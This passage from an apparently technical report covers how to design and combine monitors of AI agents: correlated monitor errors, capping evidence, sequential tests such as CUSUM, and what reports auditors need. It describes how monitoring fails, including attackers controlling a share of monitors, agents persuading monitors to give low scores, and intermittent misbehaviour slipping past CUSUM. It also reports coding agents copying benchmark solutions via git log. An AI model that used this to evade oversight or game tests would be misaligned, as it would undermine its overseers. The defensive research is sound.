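Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs that people disagree about. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a different task with firm answers, choosing the better of two responses.

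*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied the task of choosing between responses in more detail. Its main panel of ten judges used five small open models, each with two prompts. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing only the prompt style did not reduce the correlation on this dataset.

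Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a mean error correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across more than 350 models, even between models from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

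Even models with very different designs may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated JEV's most confident errors in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

None of these studies tested monitors of AI agents, but Apollo Research's work on coding-agent monitors found error correlations of up to 0.78 within a model family. The studies' exact figures will not apply to agent monitors, but it seems likely that a large panel of similar models will still be worth only a few independent ones.

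The effective number doesn't measure how accurate the judges are. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones into a panel with an effective number of 3.8. The majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three-model panel, with an effective number of only 1.4, was right 93.3% of the time. A designer should look for independence among accurate monitors and not add weak ones just to raise the effective number.

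### Rare errors and shared errors

An overall correlation also hides the difference between shared misses and shared false alarms. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two judges make the same error. If their error rates are p and q, both err with probability

pq + ρ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

One study tested 15 open models on true and false claims. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share depended about as much on the models' individual error rates as on their correlation.

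For monitors with a 1% false-alarm rate, the correlation matters far more. At ρ = 0.39, both monitors flag 0.40% of good traces, against 0.01% if they were independent, so about 97% of the joint false alarms come from the correlation. Cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove 27% of the joint false alarms. Using models from different families may therefore help an auditor more than it helped Gorbett and colleagues, provided the correlation among false alarms falls.

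Joint misses are less sensitive to correlation than joint false alarms. If each monitor misses 13% of bad traces, both miss 6.1% when their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.39 and 1.7% when they are independent. An auditor should measure the correlation between false alarms on good traces separately from the correlation between misses on bad traces.

### Many cheap verdicts, recalculated

The half rule favoured many monitors sending verdicts over a few sending scores, but it assumed independence. These are the error rates in the running example with and without a correlation of 0.39 between the monitors' evidence:

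| Monitors | Independent, exact scores | Independent, verdicts | Correlated, exact scores | Correlated, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 11.0% | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

When monitors' errors are correlated, the error rate can't fall below 21.2% with either type of report. Going from five monitors to 100 lowers it by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

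With the earlier budget of 12 bits, twelve independent verdicts had an error rate of 8.8%, while four monitors with three bits each could not get below 15.9%. With the correlation, the error rate for the twelve verdicts rises to 23.4%, and the limit for the four monitors rises to 24.9%. Verdicts are still more accurate for the same number of bits, but their advantage has shrunk from about 7 percentage points to about 1.5, and they require three times as many monitors to read the trace. Since reading is most of the cost, there is little case left for using many one-bit verdicts.

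The table is optimistic compared with Kohli's panel, because a correlation of 0.39 in the evidence produces a correlation of only 0.24 between the verdicts' errors. For the verdicts' errors to correlate at 0.39, the evidence would have to correlate at about 0.6, and the error rate could then not fall below about 26%.

The calculation also shows that more detailed scores do not fix shared errors. Replacing verdicts with exact scores gains about one percentage point with five correlated monitors, compared with four points when they are independent. Money spent on a monitor that looks at different evidence, such as system logs instead of the agent's own account, would probably help more.

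### Reports that expose shared errors

Scores do show near misses, an advantage that the equal-correlation model hides. Suppose three monitors flag traces that score 7 or more, and each gives a subtle act of sabotage a 5 when ordinary traces get a 1 or 2. If the monitors send only verdicts, the auditor receives three non-flags. If it treated these as independent, with the earlier ratio of 0.13 for each, it would cut the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of more than 400. Three scores of 5 would probably raise the odds. If all three monitors give the sabotage a 1, scores don't help either.

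A monitor can also report the evidence it relied on. Suppose three monitors each flag a trace with a likelihood ratio of 17. Two of them cite the same deletion command, and the third cites an attempt to read a password file. An auditor who sees only the ratios would multiply all three to get 4,913, but one who also sees the reasons can count the deletion once and get 289. This correction is rough because it assumes that the monitors name their real reasons, that the second monitor's reading of the deletion adds no information, and that the two acts are independent evidence. The reasons also help the auditor decide what to check. For example, if the auditor found that the user had asked for the deletion, they could dismiss two of the flags.

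Sometimes monitors' observations provide evidence only when combined. Xu and colleagues point out that when observations are dependent, the statistics that are sufficient for each sensor separately may not be sufficient for the fusion center. For example, one monitor reads an agent's final message, which says whether the agent ran the tests, and another reads the command log, which shows whether it did. Suppose all agents run the tests half the time, but honest agents report this truthfully and dishonest ones always report the opposite. Each monitor's likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so even perfect scores contain no evidence. The monitors have to report what they found so that the auditor can identify dishonest agents by comparing the message with the log.

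### Calibrating monitors together

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the monitors jointly, by running all of them on the same labelled traces and counting how often each combination of reports occurs. With many monitors, most combinations will be too rare to count reliably, so the auditor can group the traces by number of flags or by average score instead.

Suppose three monitors each flag 20 of 2,000 good traces and 40 of 50 bad ones. If the monitors erred independently, three flags would have a likelihood ratio of 512,000. But all three flag the same 6 good traces and the same 35 bad ones, so the ratio is 70% divided by 0.3%, or about 230. The 95% interval is wide, from about 100 to 530, but assuming independence overstates the ratio by a factor of about 2,000.

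Theory and simulation support estimating the dependence between monitors. *Distributed Bayesian Detection Under Unknown Observation Statistics* (2012) fitted a model of this dependence to data from simulated sensors, and detection was much better than when the auditor assumed independence. The evidence for language models is more mixed. Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted labels to estimate accuracy and shared errors and to choose a voting rule, but on eight factuality datasets, neither of the two special rules they tested had higher overall precision than a plain majority vote. Joint calibration may be more useful for estimating how much evidence a set of flags provides than for improving the auditor's choice of traces.

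An auditor should not rely on one average correlation as a warning sign. Hossain and colleagues simulated a bias shared by a subgroup of judges by reversing the correct answers on cases where those judges already favoured the other response. As they increased the share of such cases to 20%, the panel's majorities became less reliable, but the panel looked more independent because the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

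Gorbett and colleagues check for shared errors without labels by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. A company could ask its monitors whether an agent had permission for an action and, separately, whether it lacked permission. The check finds only contradictions, so it would miss the error if both monitors consistently answered that the agent had permission when it didn't.

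### When dependence does no harm

Dependence between monitors can help if their errors tend to go in opposite directions and so cancel out. According to the formula for the effective number, five monitors whose errors have a correlation of −0.1 are equivalent to 8.3 independent ones.

Shared noise can even be useful if one monitor's report contains the noise and not the signal. Suppose the first monitor in the running example reads the suspect trace, and a second reads a trace known to be harmless, from the same agent doing the same kind of task. The second score doesn't depend on whether the suspect trace is good or bad, but unusual features of the task affect both scores, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the auditor subtracts 0.8 times the second score from the first, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6 and the difference between good and bad traces stays the same. The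 probability of error falls from 30.9% to 20.2%, the same as with 2.8 independent monitors reading the suspect trace. If the second monitor's errors were independent of the first's, its score would be useless. The auditor needs scores for this method because it can't subtract part of one verdict from another.

If each monitor reads a different trace and the auditor judges each trace separately, dependence between the monitors doesn't affect those judgments. It still matters when the auditor tests the fleet as a whole.

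### Capping what one monitor can contribute

A monitor can also fail and send a report unrelated to the trace. Suppose five monitors in the running example read a good trace, and a software error makes one of them report an x of 20. Its log-likelihood ratio is 19.5, and the other four monitors' ratios add up to about −2, so the auditor becomes almost certain that the trace is bad. If the monitors had sent verdicts, the broken one could have added at most 0.8, and four non-flags would have subtracted 3.2.

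A verdict limits the damage because it can carry only a limited amount of evidence. The auditor can get the same protection with a score by capping it. Huber worked out the best cap for a single decision-maker in 1965. *Topics in Decentralized Detection* (Veeravalli, 1992) extended the result to sensors that report to a fusion center, and Veeravalli published this work with Başar and Poor in 1994.

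The model assumes that a share ε of the evidence can come from any source whatever and the rest follows the known distributions. The designer prepares for the faults that would do the most harm. Against those, the best test uses the ordinary likelihood ratio within a certain range and replaces anything outside it with the nearest limit. If ε is the same for good and bad traces, the upper limit c is the solution of

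P(L < c | good) + P(L ≥ c | bad) / c = 1 / (1 − ε)

where L is the likelihood ratio. In the running example, the lower limit is 1/c. These are the limits:

| Share of faulty evidence | Highest ratio credited | Lowest ratio credited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 0.39 |

When 1% of the evidence is faulty, the cap changes about 16% of the reports from working monitors. An auditor who needs a ratio of 20 can no longer act on one monitor's report alone, but two monitors at the cap give a combined ratio of 24. When 5% of the evidence is faulty, the auditor needs four monitors at the cap to reach 20.

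Veeravalli proves that the false-alarm and miss rates can't exceed their worst-case values if the monitors are independent, their thresholds are designed for the worst case, and the real distributions stay within the assumed limits. This holds for verdicts and for scores with any number of levels. The proof doesn't cover a faulty update that breaks every monitor on the same day.

The limits are tight in this example because the monitors are weak, but even a very good monitor has a limit. If it malfunctions on 1% of good traces and may then report anything, the auditor can't safely assign any of its reports a ratio above about 100.

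The lower limit matters as much as the upper one because, without it, a single monitor could outweigh several justified warnings if an agent persuaded it to give a low score, or if it crashed and returned a score of zero.

A cap of 4.9 discards most of the weight of decisive evidence, such as a command that copies credentials to an outside server. The auditor can use the capped ratio to decide whether to stop an agent automatically, and send any trace with a very high uncapped score to a person. A false alarm then wastes one review. The auditor should also limit how many reviews any one monitor can trigger, so that a broken monitor that gives every trace a 10 doesn't fill the whole queue.

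### How many reversed reports the auditor can tolerate

Some faults reverse a monitor's reports, for instance when someone swaps the labels for "safe" and "unsafe" in its instructions. An auditor that knows which monitor is reversed can flip its verdicts back, so the danger comes from reversals the auditor can't identify.

If each verdict has the same chance a of being reversed, whatever the trace, the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is multiplied by 1 − 2a. When half of the verdicts are reversed, a flag is equally likely for good and bad traces, so adding monitors cannot help.

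The loss is severe well before that point. In the running example, when the group is large, the auditor needs 1.6 times as many monitors if 10% of the verdicts are reversed, about 4 times as many if 25% are, and 27 times as many if 40% are.

Deliberate sabotage of the monitoring can succeed with fewer monitors. Suppose an attacker controls a share of them and knows which traces are bad. The controlled monitors flag every good trace and no bad one. If the honest monitors have detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, and the auditor can't tell the two groups apart, flags become equally common on good and bad traces when the attacker's share reaches

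(D − F) / (1 + D − F)

The share of monitors an attacker needs to disable the system is 28% for the weak monitors in the running example and 46% for monitors with an 87% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Better monitors raise this share, which makes the system harder to disable, but it always stays below one half. Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't change it.

### Telling silence from failure

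If a monitor reports only when it flags something, the auditor can't tell whether silence means the monitor found nothing or wasn't running. For the monitor with an 87% detection rate, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.13 if the monitor ran, and 1 if it was down for reasons unrelated to the trace. An auditor who knows only that the monitor is down 10% of the time has to average over the two possibilities, which gives silence a ratio of 0.22.

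Shared outages do much more harm. If five independent monitors all stay silent, the odds of misbehaviour fall by a factor of about 26,000. If there is a 1% chance that the same outage has stopped all five, the odds fall by a factor of only about 95. Adding more monitors to the same system can't raise this factor much above 100.

To remedy this, each monitor can regularly send a signal that it is running, which engineers call a *heartbeat*. A useful heartbeat includes the trace's identifier and how much of the trace the monitor read, since a program can be running and still receive empty files. Occasionally giving the monitor test traces with known misbehaviour would show whether it can still detect any. If the monitor sends a score for every trace, the scores serve as heartbeats without extra messages, which is another reason to prefer scores to flags alone.

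An auditor can also detect a failed monitor by waiting for a gap in its flags, but this is slow. A working monitor that flags 1% of traces has a 5% chance of flagging none of the next 300. If it flags only 0.01%, the auditor needs about 30,000 traces without a flag to be equally confident that something is wrong.

When a report is missing, the auditor should leave that monitor out of the sum instead of counting it as a non-flag, and adjust any rule that depends on the number of flags. The exception is when agents can interfere with the monitoring, because a missing report may then be evidence that the trace is bad. For example, if reports are missing for 1% of good traces and 10% of bad ones, a missing report has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the trace being bad.

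## Reporting on agents that run for a long time

So far, every monitor in this report has read a finished trace and reported on it once. But an agent may work for days, and an auditor who waits until the end may learn of sabotage too late to stop it. The monitor therefore needs a rule for when to report as well as what to report. The theory of *sequential detection* covers such rules. Its theorems mostly assume that the steps of a run provide independent evidence with known probabilities. The step counts below are calculated from a mathematical model, and the measurements on language models come at the end.

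### Adding up evidence during a run

Suppose a monitor rates each step as the agent takes it, and the auditor needs a likelihood ratio of 20 to investigate, as in the earlier examples. These are the ratios for eight steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for this step | 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Combined ratio so far | 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 19 | 17 | 34 |

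No single step has a ratio above 3, so a monitor that compares each step's ratio with 20 never flags anything. The combined ratio passes 20 at the eighth step.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* turns this into a rule. After each step, the monitor adds the step's log-likelihood ratio to a running total. If the total reaches an upper bound, the auditor acts, and if it falls to a lower bound, the auditor clears the run. Otherwise the monitor waits for the next step. Wald's approximations for the bounds are

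upper bound = ln[(1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate]

lower bound = ln[miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)]

For a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the bounds are 4.5 and −2.3. If the steps are independent and identically distributed, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average, for either good or bad runs (Yilmaz, Moustakides and Wang, 2011, *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Based on Level-triggered Sampling*).

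To see how much this saves, take the running example but make each step's evidence much weaker, with the two bell curves only 0.2 standard deviations apart. Even a step three standard deviations above the average for good steps has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. These are the average numbers of steps to a decision with the same two error rates:

| What the auditor uses | Bad run | Good run |
|---|---|---|
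| Exact evidence, with a decision after a fixed number of steps | 325 | 325 |
| Exact evidence, with a sequential test | 190 | 110 |
| A verdict on each step with the threshold midway between the curves, with a sequential test | 300 | 175 |
| A verdict on each step with a 1% false-alarm rate, with a sequential test | 2,000 | 1,400 |

A monitor that sends a fresh verdict at each step makes the auditor wait over one and a half times as long, even with a well-placed threshold. With a strict threshold, the wait is more than ten times as long. An auditor who acts on the first flag instead of adding up the verdicts does worse still. If the monitor has a 1% chance of flagging a good run at each step, 95% of good runs get at least one flag within 300 steps.

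### Reporting when the total has moved

A monitor that keeps the running total itself doesn't need to report at every step. In *level-triggered* reporting, which Yilmaz and colleagues studied for radio receivers, the monitor sends one bit whenever its total has risen or fallen by a set amount since the last report. The auditor adds or subtracts that amount and applies the sequential test to the result.

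If the trigger in the weak-evidence example is 1.125, an "up" report has a likelihood ratio of about 3. The auditor's total reaches the upper bound of 4.5 after four more ups than downs, and reaches −2.25, close to the lower bound, after two more downs than ups. If small overshoots are ignored, the monitor reports about once every 29 steps. The auditor needs about seven one-bit reports to decide on a bad run and four to decide on a good one, and takes no more steps than it would with the exact evidence. With a verdict sent at every step, a bad run would use 300 bits and the auditor would still decide later.

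When the evidence comes in larger jumps, the auditor can undercount it, as the eight steps in the first table show. Suppose the monitor reports whenever the combined ratio has changed by a factor of 3 since its last report. It sends an "up" after step 2, when the ratio is exactly 3, and another after step 6. By then the ratio has risen by a further factor of 6.3, but the auditor counts only 3. After step 8 the auditor's ratio is 9, while the true one is 34. If the monitor carried the uncounted part forward, it would send a third "up" at step 8, and the auditor would reach 27 and investigate.

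Fellouris and Moustakides (2009), in *Decentralized Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Asynchronous Communication*, proved that when evidence accumulates smoothly, without jumps, one-bit reports lengthen the average delay by at most a constant compared with full reporting, however low the error rates have to be. With jumps, the loss can grow with the length of the run. Yilmaz, Moustakides and Wang (2012), in *Channel-aware Decentralized Detection via Level-triggered Sampling*, show that the average delay for a bad run is then, up to a constant,

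ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / evidence that reaches the auditor per step

If jumps cost the auditor 5% of the evidence, decisions take about 5% longer.

The 2011 paper proves that two changes reduce this loss. If the monitor reports less often as the required error rates fall, the percentage by which its delay exceeds that of full reporting shrinks toward zero. If it also sends a few bits about the size of each overshoot, the extra delay stays below a constant, and the number of bits needed grows extremely slowly. For error rates of one in a million and a report every four steps on average, the formulas give about three bits per report, compared with five for reports on a fixed schedule. In simulations with two receivers, one-bit level-triggered reports outperformed unrounded reports sent every fourth step, at the error rates that one-bit reports can achieve.

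If the auditor is a program, an AI monitor may as well send the total after every step. Level-triggered reports make more sense when each report interrupts a person or starts an expensive second check.

### Changing the threshold during a run

Some monitors can't keep a total, for instance because each call to the model covers one step and has no memory of the others. If such a monitor sends verdicts, using the same threshold at every step isn't always optimal. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan proved this in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection*, refuting a conjecture by Veeravalli, Başar and Poor.

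Their counterexample is almost the same as the earlier one, in which each observation shows no sign, an ambiguous sign or a clear sign of misbehaviour. These occur in 80%, 19.99% and 0.01% of observations when the truth is "good", and in a third of observations each when it is "bad". The prior probability of "bad" is 8%, the penalty for a wrong decision is 1 and the penalty for each observation is 0.01.

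| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always flag ambiguous and clear signs (loose) | 0.0567 |
| Always flag only clear signs (strict) | 0.0532 |
| Loose for the first observation, then strict | 0.0528 |

The loose threshold is slightly better at clearing good runs, while the strict one is far better at confirming bad ones. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, a loose verdict provides 0.46 nats per step on a good run and 0.51 on a bad one, and a strict verdict provides 0.40 and 2.43. When observations are very cheap, the expected cost is proportional to

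P(good) / divergence on good runs + P(bad) / divergence on bad runs

If 20% of runs are bad, alternating between the two thresholds leads to 3.5% less loss than always using the strict one. Alternating has an advantage only when between about 10% and 37% of runs are bad. When 1 run in 1,000 is bad, nearly all the loss comes from clearing good runs, and using the loose threshold alone is better than alternating. A company looking for rare misbehaviour probably loses little by keeping one threshold, provided it picks the right one.

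Feedback from the auditor helps more. *Decentralized Multihypothesis Sequential Detection* (Wang and Mei, 2010) describes a scheme in which the auditor sends the sensor a quick preliminary guess, and the sensor then switches to the rule that best confirms it. The paper proves that when each observation adds very little loss, this scheme is as good as any other with one-bit messages and the same limited memory. In the example with 20% bad runs, switching to the loose threshold after a guess of "good" and the strict one after "bad" would reduce the loss by about 12% compared with always using the strict threshold.

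Memory can help a monitor more than feedback does. In Wang and Mei's example, which has three hypotheses and normally distributed evidence, the scheme is guaranteed to reach only 63% of the efficiency of an auditor with all the data. A monitor that keeps a running total can come much closer to 100%. A simple way to do this with a language model is to include the total and a list of earlier findings in the prompt for the next step.

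### Misbehaviour that starts partway through

The sequential test assumes that a run is good or bad from the start. But an agent might work normally for 1,000 steps and then find a password it shouldn't use. The test would have cleared the agent after about 110 steps. If the monitor had kept updating its total with no lower bound, the total would have fallen to about −20 in the weak-evidence example, and it would take 1,000 bad steps to bring it back to zero.

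*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of this step)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a bound. This total equals the strongest evidence for a change over all possible starting points, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. That paper uses CUSUM to find where a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. *Many Steps into One* (2026) credits the method to Page in 1954 and the proofs that it is optimal to Lorden, Moustakides and Lai.

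CUSUM raises a false alarm on any run that continues long enough, so the designer chooses an average time between false alarms instead of a false-alarm rate. In the weak-evidence example, a bound of 6 gives about one false alarm per 25,000 steps and detects a change after about 260 steps on average. Raising the bound by 2.3 makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds only about 115 steps to the delay.

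This trade-off matters for a large fleet. If 30,000 agents each take 1,000 steps a day, a bound of 6 produces about 1,200 false alarms a day. A bound of 9.2 reduces that to about 50 but raises the delay to 420 steps.

Veeravalli later studied a decentralized version, in which several sensors send short messages to a fusion center that looks for the change. If four independent monitors read every step of the weak-evidence run and the auditor applies CUSUM to their combined reports, the delay falls from 260 steps to about 80 with exact scores or 120 with verdicts, at one false alarm per 25,000 steps.

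CUSUM can fail if the agent misbehaves only now and then. In this model, if fewer than half of the steps are bad, the total drifts down on average, and the alarm may take as long to sound as a false alarm would. A designer who expects only a tenth of a bad run's steps to be bad should replace each step's likelihood ratio L with 0.9 + 0.1 L. A reassuring step then lowers the total by at most about 0.1, so harmless work can't quickly cancel strong evidence of misbehavior. This doesn't help when the evidence from each step is very weak, because diluting it tenfold means the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many steps.

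### Steps that repeat the same suspicion

The steps of a real run aren't independent. Suppose a monitor finds an odd file name at step 10, gives it a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and repeats that ratio in each of the next four ratings because of the same file name. Multiplying the five ratios gives 98, enough to pass the upper bound of 4.5, although the evidence still justifies a ratio of only 2.5.

Even a slight correlation between steps can also greatly limit the evidence from a long run. The formula for the effective number of monitors applies to steps too. If the errors on every pair of steps have a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because the whole task looks unusual, then any number of steps provides at most as much evidence as 20 independent ones. In the weak-evidence example, identifying a bad run took about 190 independent steps.

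In principle, the auditor can correct for this by asking how probable each score is given all the earlier ones:

P(this score | earlier scores, bad) / P(this score | earlier scores, good)

A score that repeats the last one is then nearly certain in both cases, so its ratio is close to 1. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that change detection for language models should look for a change in how scores depend on the past. Estimating these probabilities takes many labelled runs, and the sequential test is no longer exactly optimal.

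Calibrating on whole runs is easier. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies its test to runs known to be good, records the highest value the test reaches in each run, and sets the bound so that few new good runs will exceed it. This limits false alarms no matter how the steps within a run depend on each other, as long as the runs are independent and new runs resemble the old ones. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 90% confidence, a company needs at least 230 good runs. With exactly 230, the bound is the highest value reached in any of them.

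### Tests on language models

The available tests look for failed tasks, wrong answers and harmful replies, which are easier to label than sabotage. Sadhuka and colleagues used six sets of mathematical problems and general questions, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. A second model scored each run after every step, and a simple classifier learned likelihood ratios from the whole sequence of scores. These are the results on one set of questions, with the false-alarm rate capped at 40%:

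| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 78% | 31% |
| Calibrated threshold on each score | 36% | 12% |
| Uncalibrated threshold on each score | 84% | 60% |

The first two rows aren't a fair comparison, because the sequential test also flagged more successful runs. Even so, across all six sets it caught more failures than any other method that stayed within the cap. On a set of math problems with a cap of 30%, it flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

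Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, got a less favourable result for the same sequential test. They compared it with a single calibrated threshold on step-by-step mathematics, conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies, and single harmful replies. The threshold detected about as many bad cases as the test and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the incorrect solutions. Part of that lead may come from how they measured delay. They counted only the cases each method caught, so a method that also caught difficult cases late would look slower.

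The two results are compatible if the right method depends on what a score means. One clearly wrong step can ruin a proof, so adding up weak signs may help little. And if the monitor rates the whole trace so far, its latest score may already include most of the earlier evidence. A company should test a plain threshold on the latest score before building anything more complicated.

Verdicts on single steps can also work when they are combined over a run. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns simple rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed", and updates a measure of evidence after each step. For example, if good runs trigger the rule on at most 10% of steps, a flagged step might multiply the evidence by 2.5 and an unflagged one divide it by 1.2. The method's guarantees, like those of *E-valuator*, rest on comparing whole runs, so they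 don't require independent steps. With a small coding agent on a benchmark of software repairs, the method saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results among finished runs from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that didn't need intervention. That rate is far too high for a fleet in which nearly every agent behaves well, unless an alarm only triggers a check by a stronger monitor.

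CUSUM is harder to calibrate on real agents because someone has to label when the problem began. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM to how surprising an agent's behaviour is, cites earlier work on automated methods for tracing failures after the fact. These methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

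## Deciding when to send a summary or the full record

An auditor who receives an alarm knows that a run has probably gone wrong, but not what the agent did. If the auditor has only one yes-or-no question, fixed in advance, a likelihood ratio is enough, because it keeps all the information in the record that is relevant to that question. Auditors often need more. The evidence on what else to send them consists of a few theorems about what one trace can show and a larger number of measurements on language models, many of them now old.

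### When a score isn't enough

Auditors sometimes learn what to look for only after the monitors have reported. Some coding agents on a popular benchmark used `git log`, a command that displays a project's history, to find the official solution and copy it. *Hodoscope* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when shown one such action, called it "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after it was given a report of the exploit. A company that had kept only scores would have to rerun its monitor on all the old traces with new instructions. If the monitor had also listed the commands each agent ran, a text search would find the affected traces. When auditors may later need to look for something new, a report has to describe in neutral terms what the agent did, as well as how suspicious it looked.

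A score is also too little when the auditor can judge the evidence better than the monitor can. Suppose a monitor gives every mass deletion of cluster jobs a likelihood ratio of 5 because it can't tell which deletions were authorized. The auditor can look up the approvals, and would give authorized deletions a ratio of 0.1 and unauthorized ones a ratio of 50. The auditor can't make this correction from the 5 alone, so the report has to include the facts the auditor would use. In this case, those are the jobs the agent deleted, their owners and the time.

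An auditor can detect some misbehaviour only by comparing traces. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each request deserves a low score in both cases. To distinguish testing from fraud, the auditor needs the same details from every trace, such as the account, the site and the button.

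Finally, the person acting on a report may need to know the reasons behind it. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a system that flags a possible compliance violation while an agent is taking on a new client. A human reviewer then has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory. A score of 8 out of 10 isn't enough to decide that, and the company can't give it to the client as an explanation. The reviewer needs the information the agent relied on, the rule it applied and the places in the trace that show both.

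### A limit on what one trace can show

Even the full record doesn't always show whether a fault occurred. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies a service that handles several customers at once. If a customer asks for a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and a fault has mixed in another customer's data, the assistant may give a wrong address that looks just like a correct one. Confirming the leak takes two runs, the original and a repeat in which only the other customer's data has changed. If the answer changes too, the assistant used data it should not have.

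Xu scores monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad traces they block and the share of good traces they approve. This equals ½ + ½ × (detection rate − false-alarm rate). The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference between those two rates that any rule could achieve. For every monitor that reads one trace, it follows that

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

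This is a theorem, and a likelihood ratio test reaches the limit. In the running example, TV is 0.38 and the limit is 69.1%, which matches a single monitor's 30.9% error rate. When good and bad traces look exactly alike, TV is 0 and even the best monitor does no better than chance.

To control TV in the experiments, Xu gave each of 40 kinds of personal detail a pool of four equally plausible values. A coin toss decided which of two values from the pool was the customer's own, so correct and leaked answers looked the same and TV was 0. In other cases, the leaked value came from a different kind of detail, as in "your delivery address is O+". When every leak was mismatched like this, TV was 1 and a perfect score was possible.

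When TV was 0, nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When TV was 1, they averaged only 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%.

Much of this shortfall came from the monitors' instructions. When Xu added a rule to check whether the value was the right kind for the requested field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. With TV at 0, the rule made no difference, as the theorem requires.

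More specific instructions don't help every model, though. *Hodoscope* added six examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rate rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor. The examples may have drawn its attention away from other kinds of cheating. A company should therefore retest its instructions whenever it changes the model.

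Xu also tested what a second run adds, using leaks that one trace could not reveal:

| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two runs that really took place | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One trace and the customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The last row covers six models, and the other rows cover nine. The monitors needed both the extra information and a rule for using it. Asking them to imagine the second run did not help. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess from the pool. Usually they repeated the value they had already seen.

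Xu also offered the models the answer "cannot verify" on cases that nobody could have decided from one trace, and they chose it only 12.6% of the time. An auditor therefore can't rely on a monitor to flag when the trace doesn't contain the answer.

### Choosing what to compare

An assistant may word the same answer differently each time, so whoever compares two runs has to decide which differences matter. Xu tested a narrow comparison and a broad one on answers that could also leak data in a passing remark:

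| What the monitor compared | Leaks found in the requested detail | Leaks found elsewhere | Good traces blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested detail | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole answer | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A company could use neither as it stands. Xu proves that the trade-off is unavoidable in a simple model, where an answer has several parts that change harmlessly and independently of each other. A monitor that blocks the answer if any of the compared parts differs has

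balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + P × B)

P is the probability that a leak is in one of the compared parts, and B is the probability that none of those parts changes harmlessly. Comparing more parts raises P but lowers B.

Suppose an answer has 20 parts, each equally likely to contain the leak, and each changes harmlessly 10% of the time. Comparing nine or ten of them works best, but balanced accuracy is still only 59%. If each part changes harmlessly just 1% of the time, the monitor can compare all 20 and reach 91%. Reducing harmless variation helps far more than choosing the right parts. One way to reduce it is to compare structured fields, such as the address itself, instead of the sentences that contain them.

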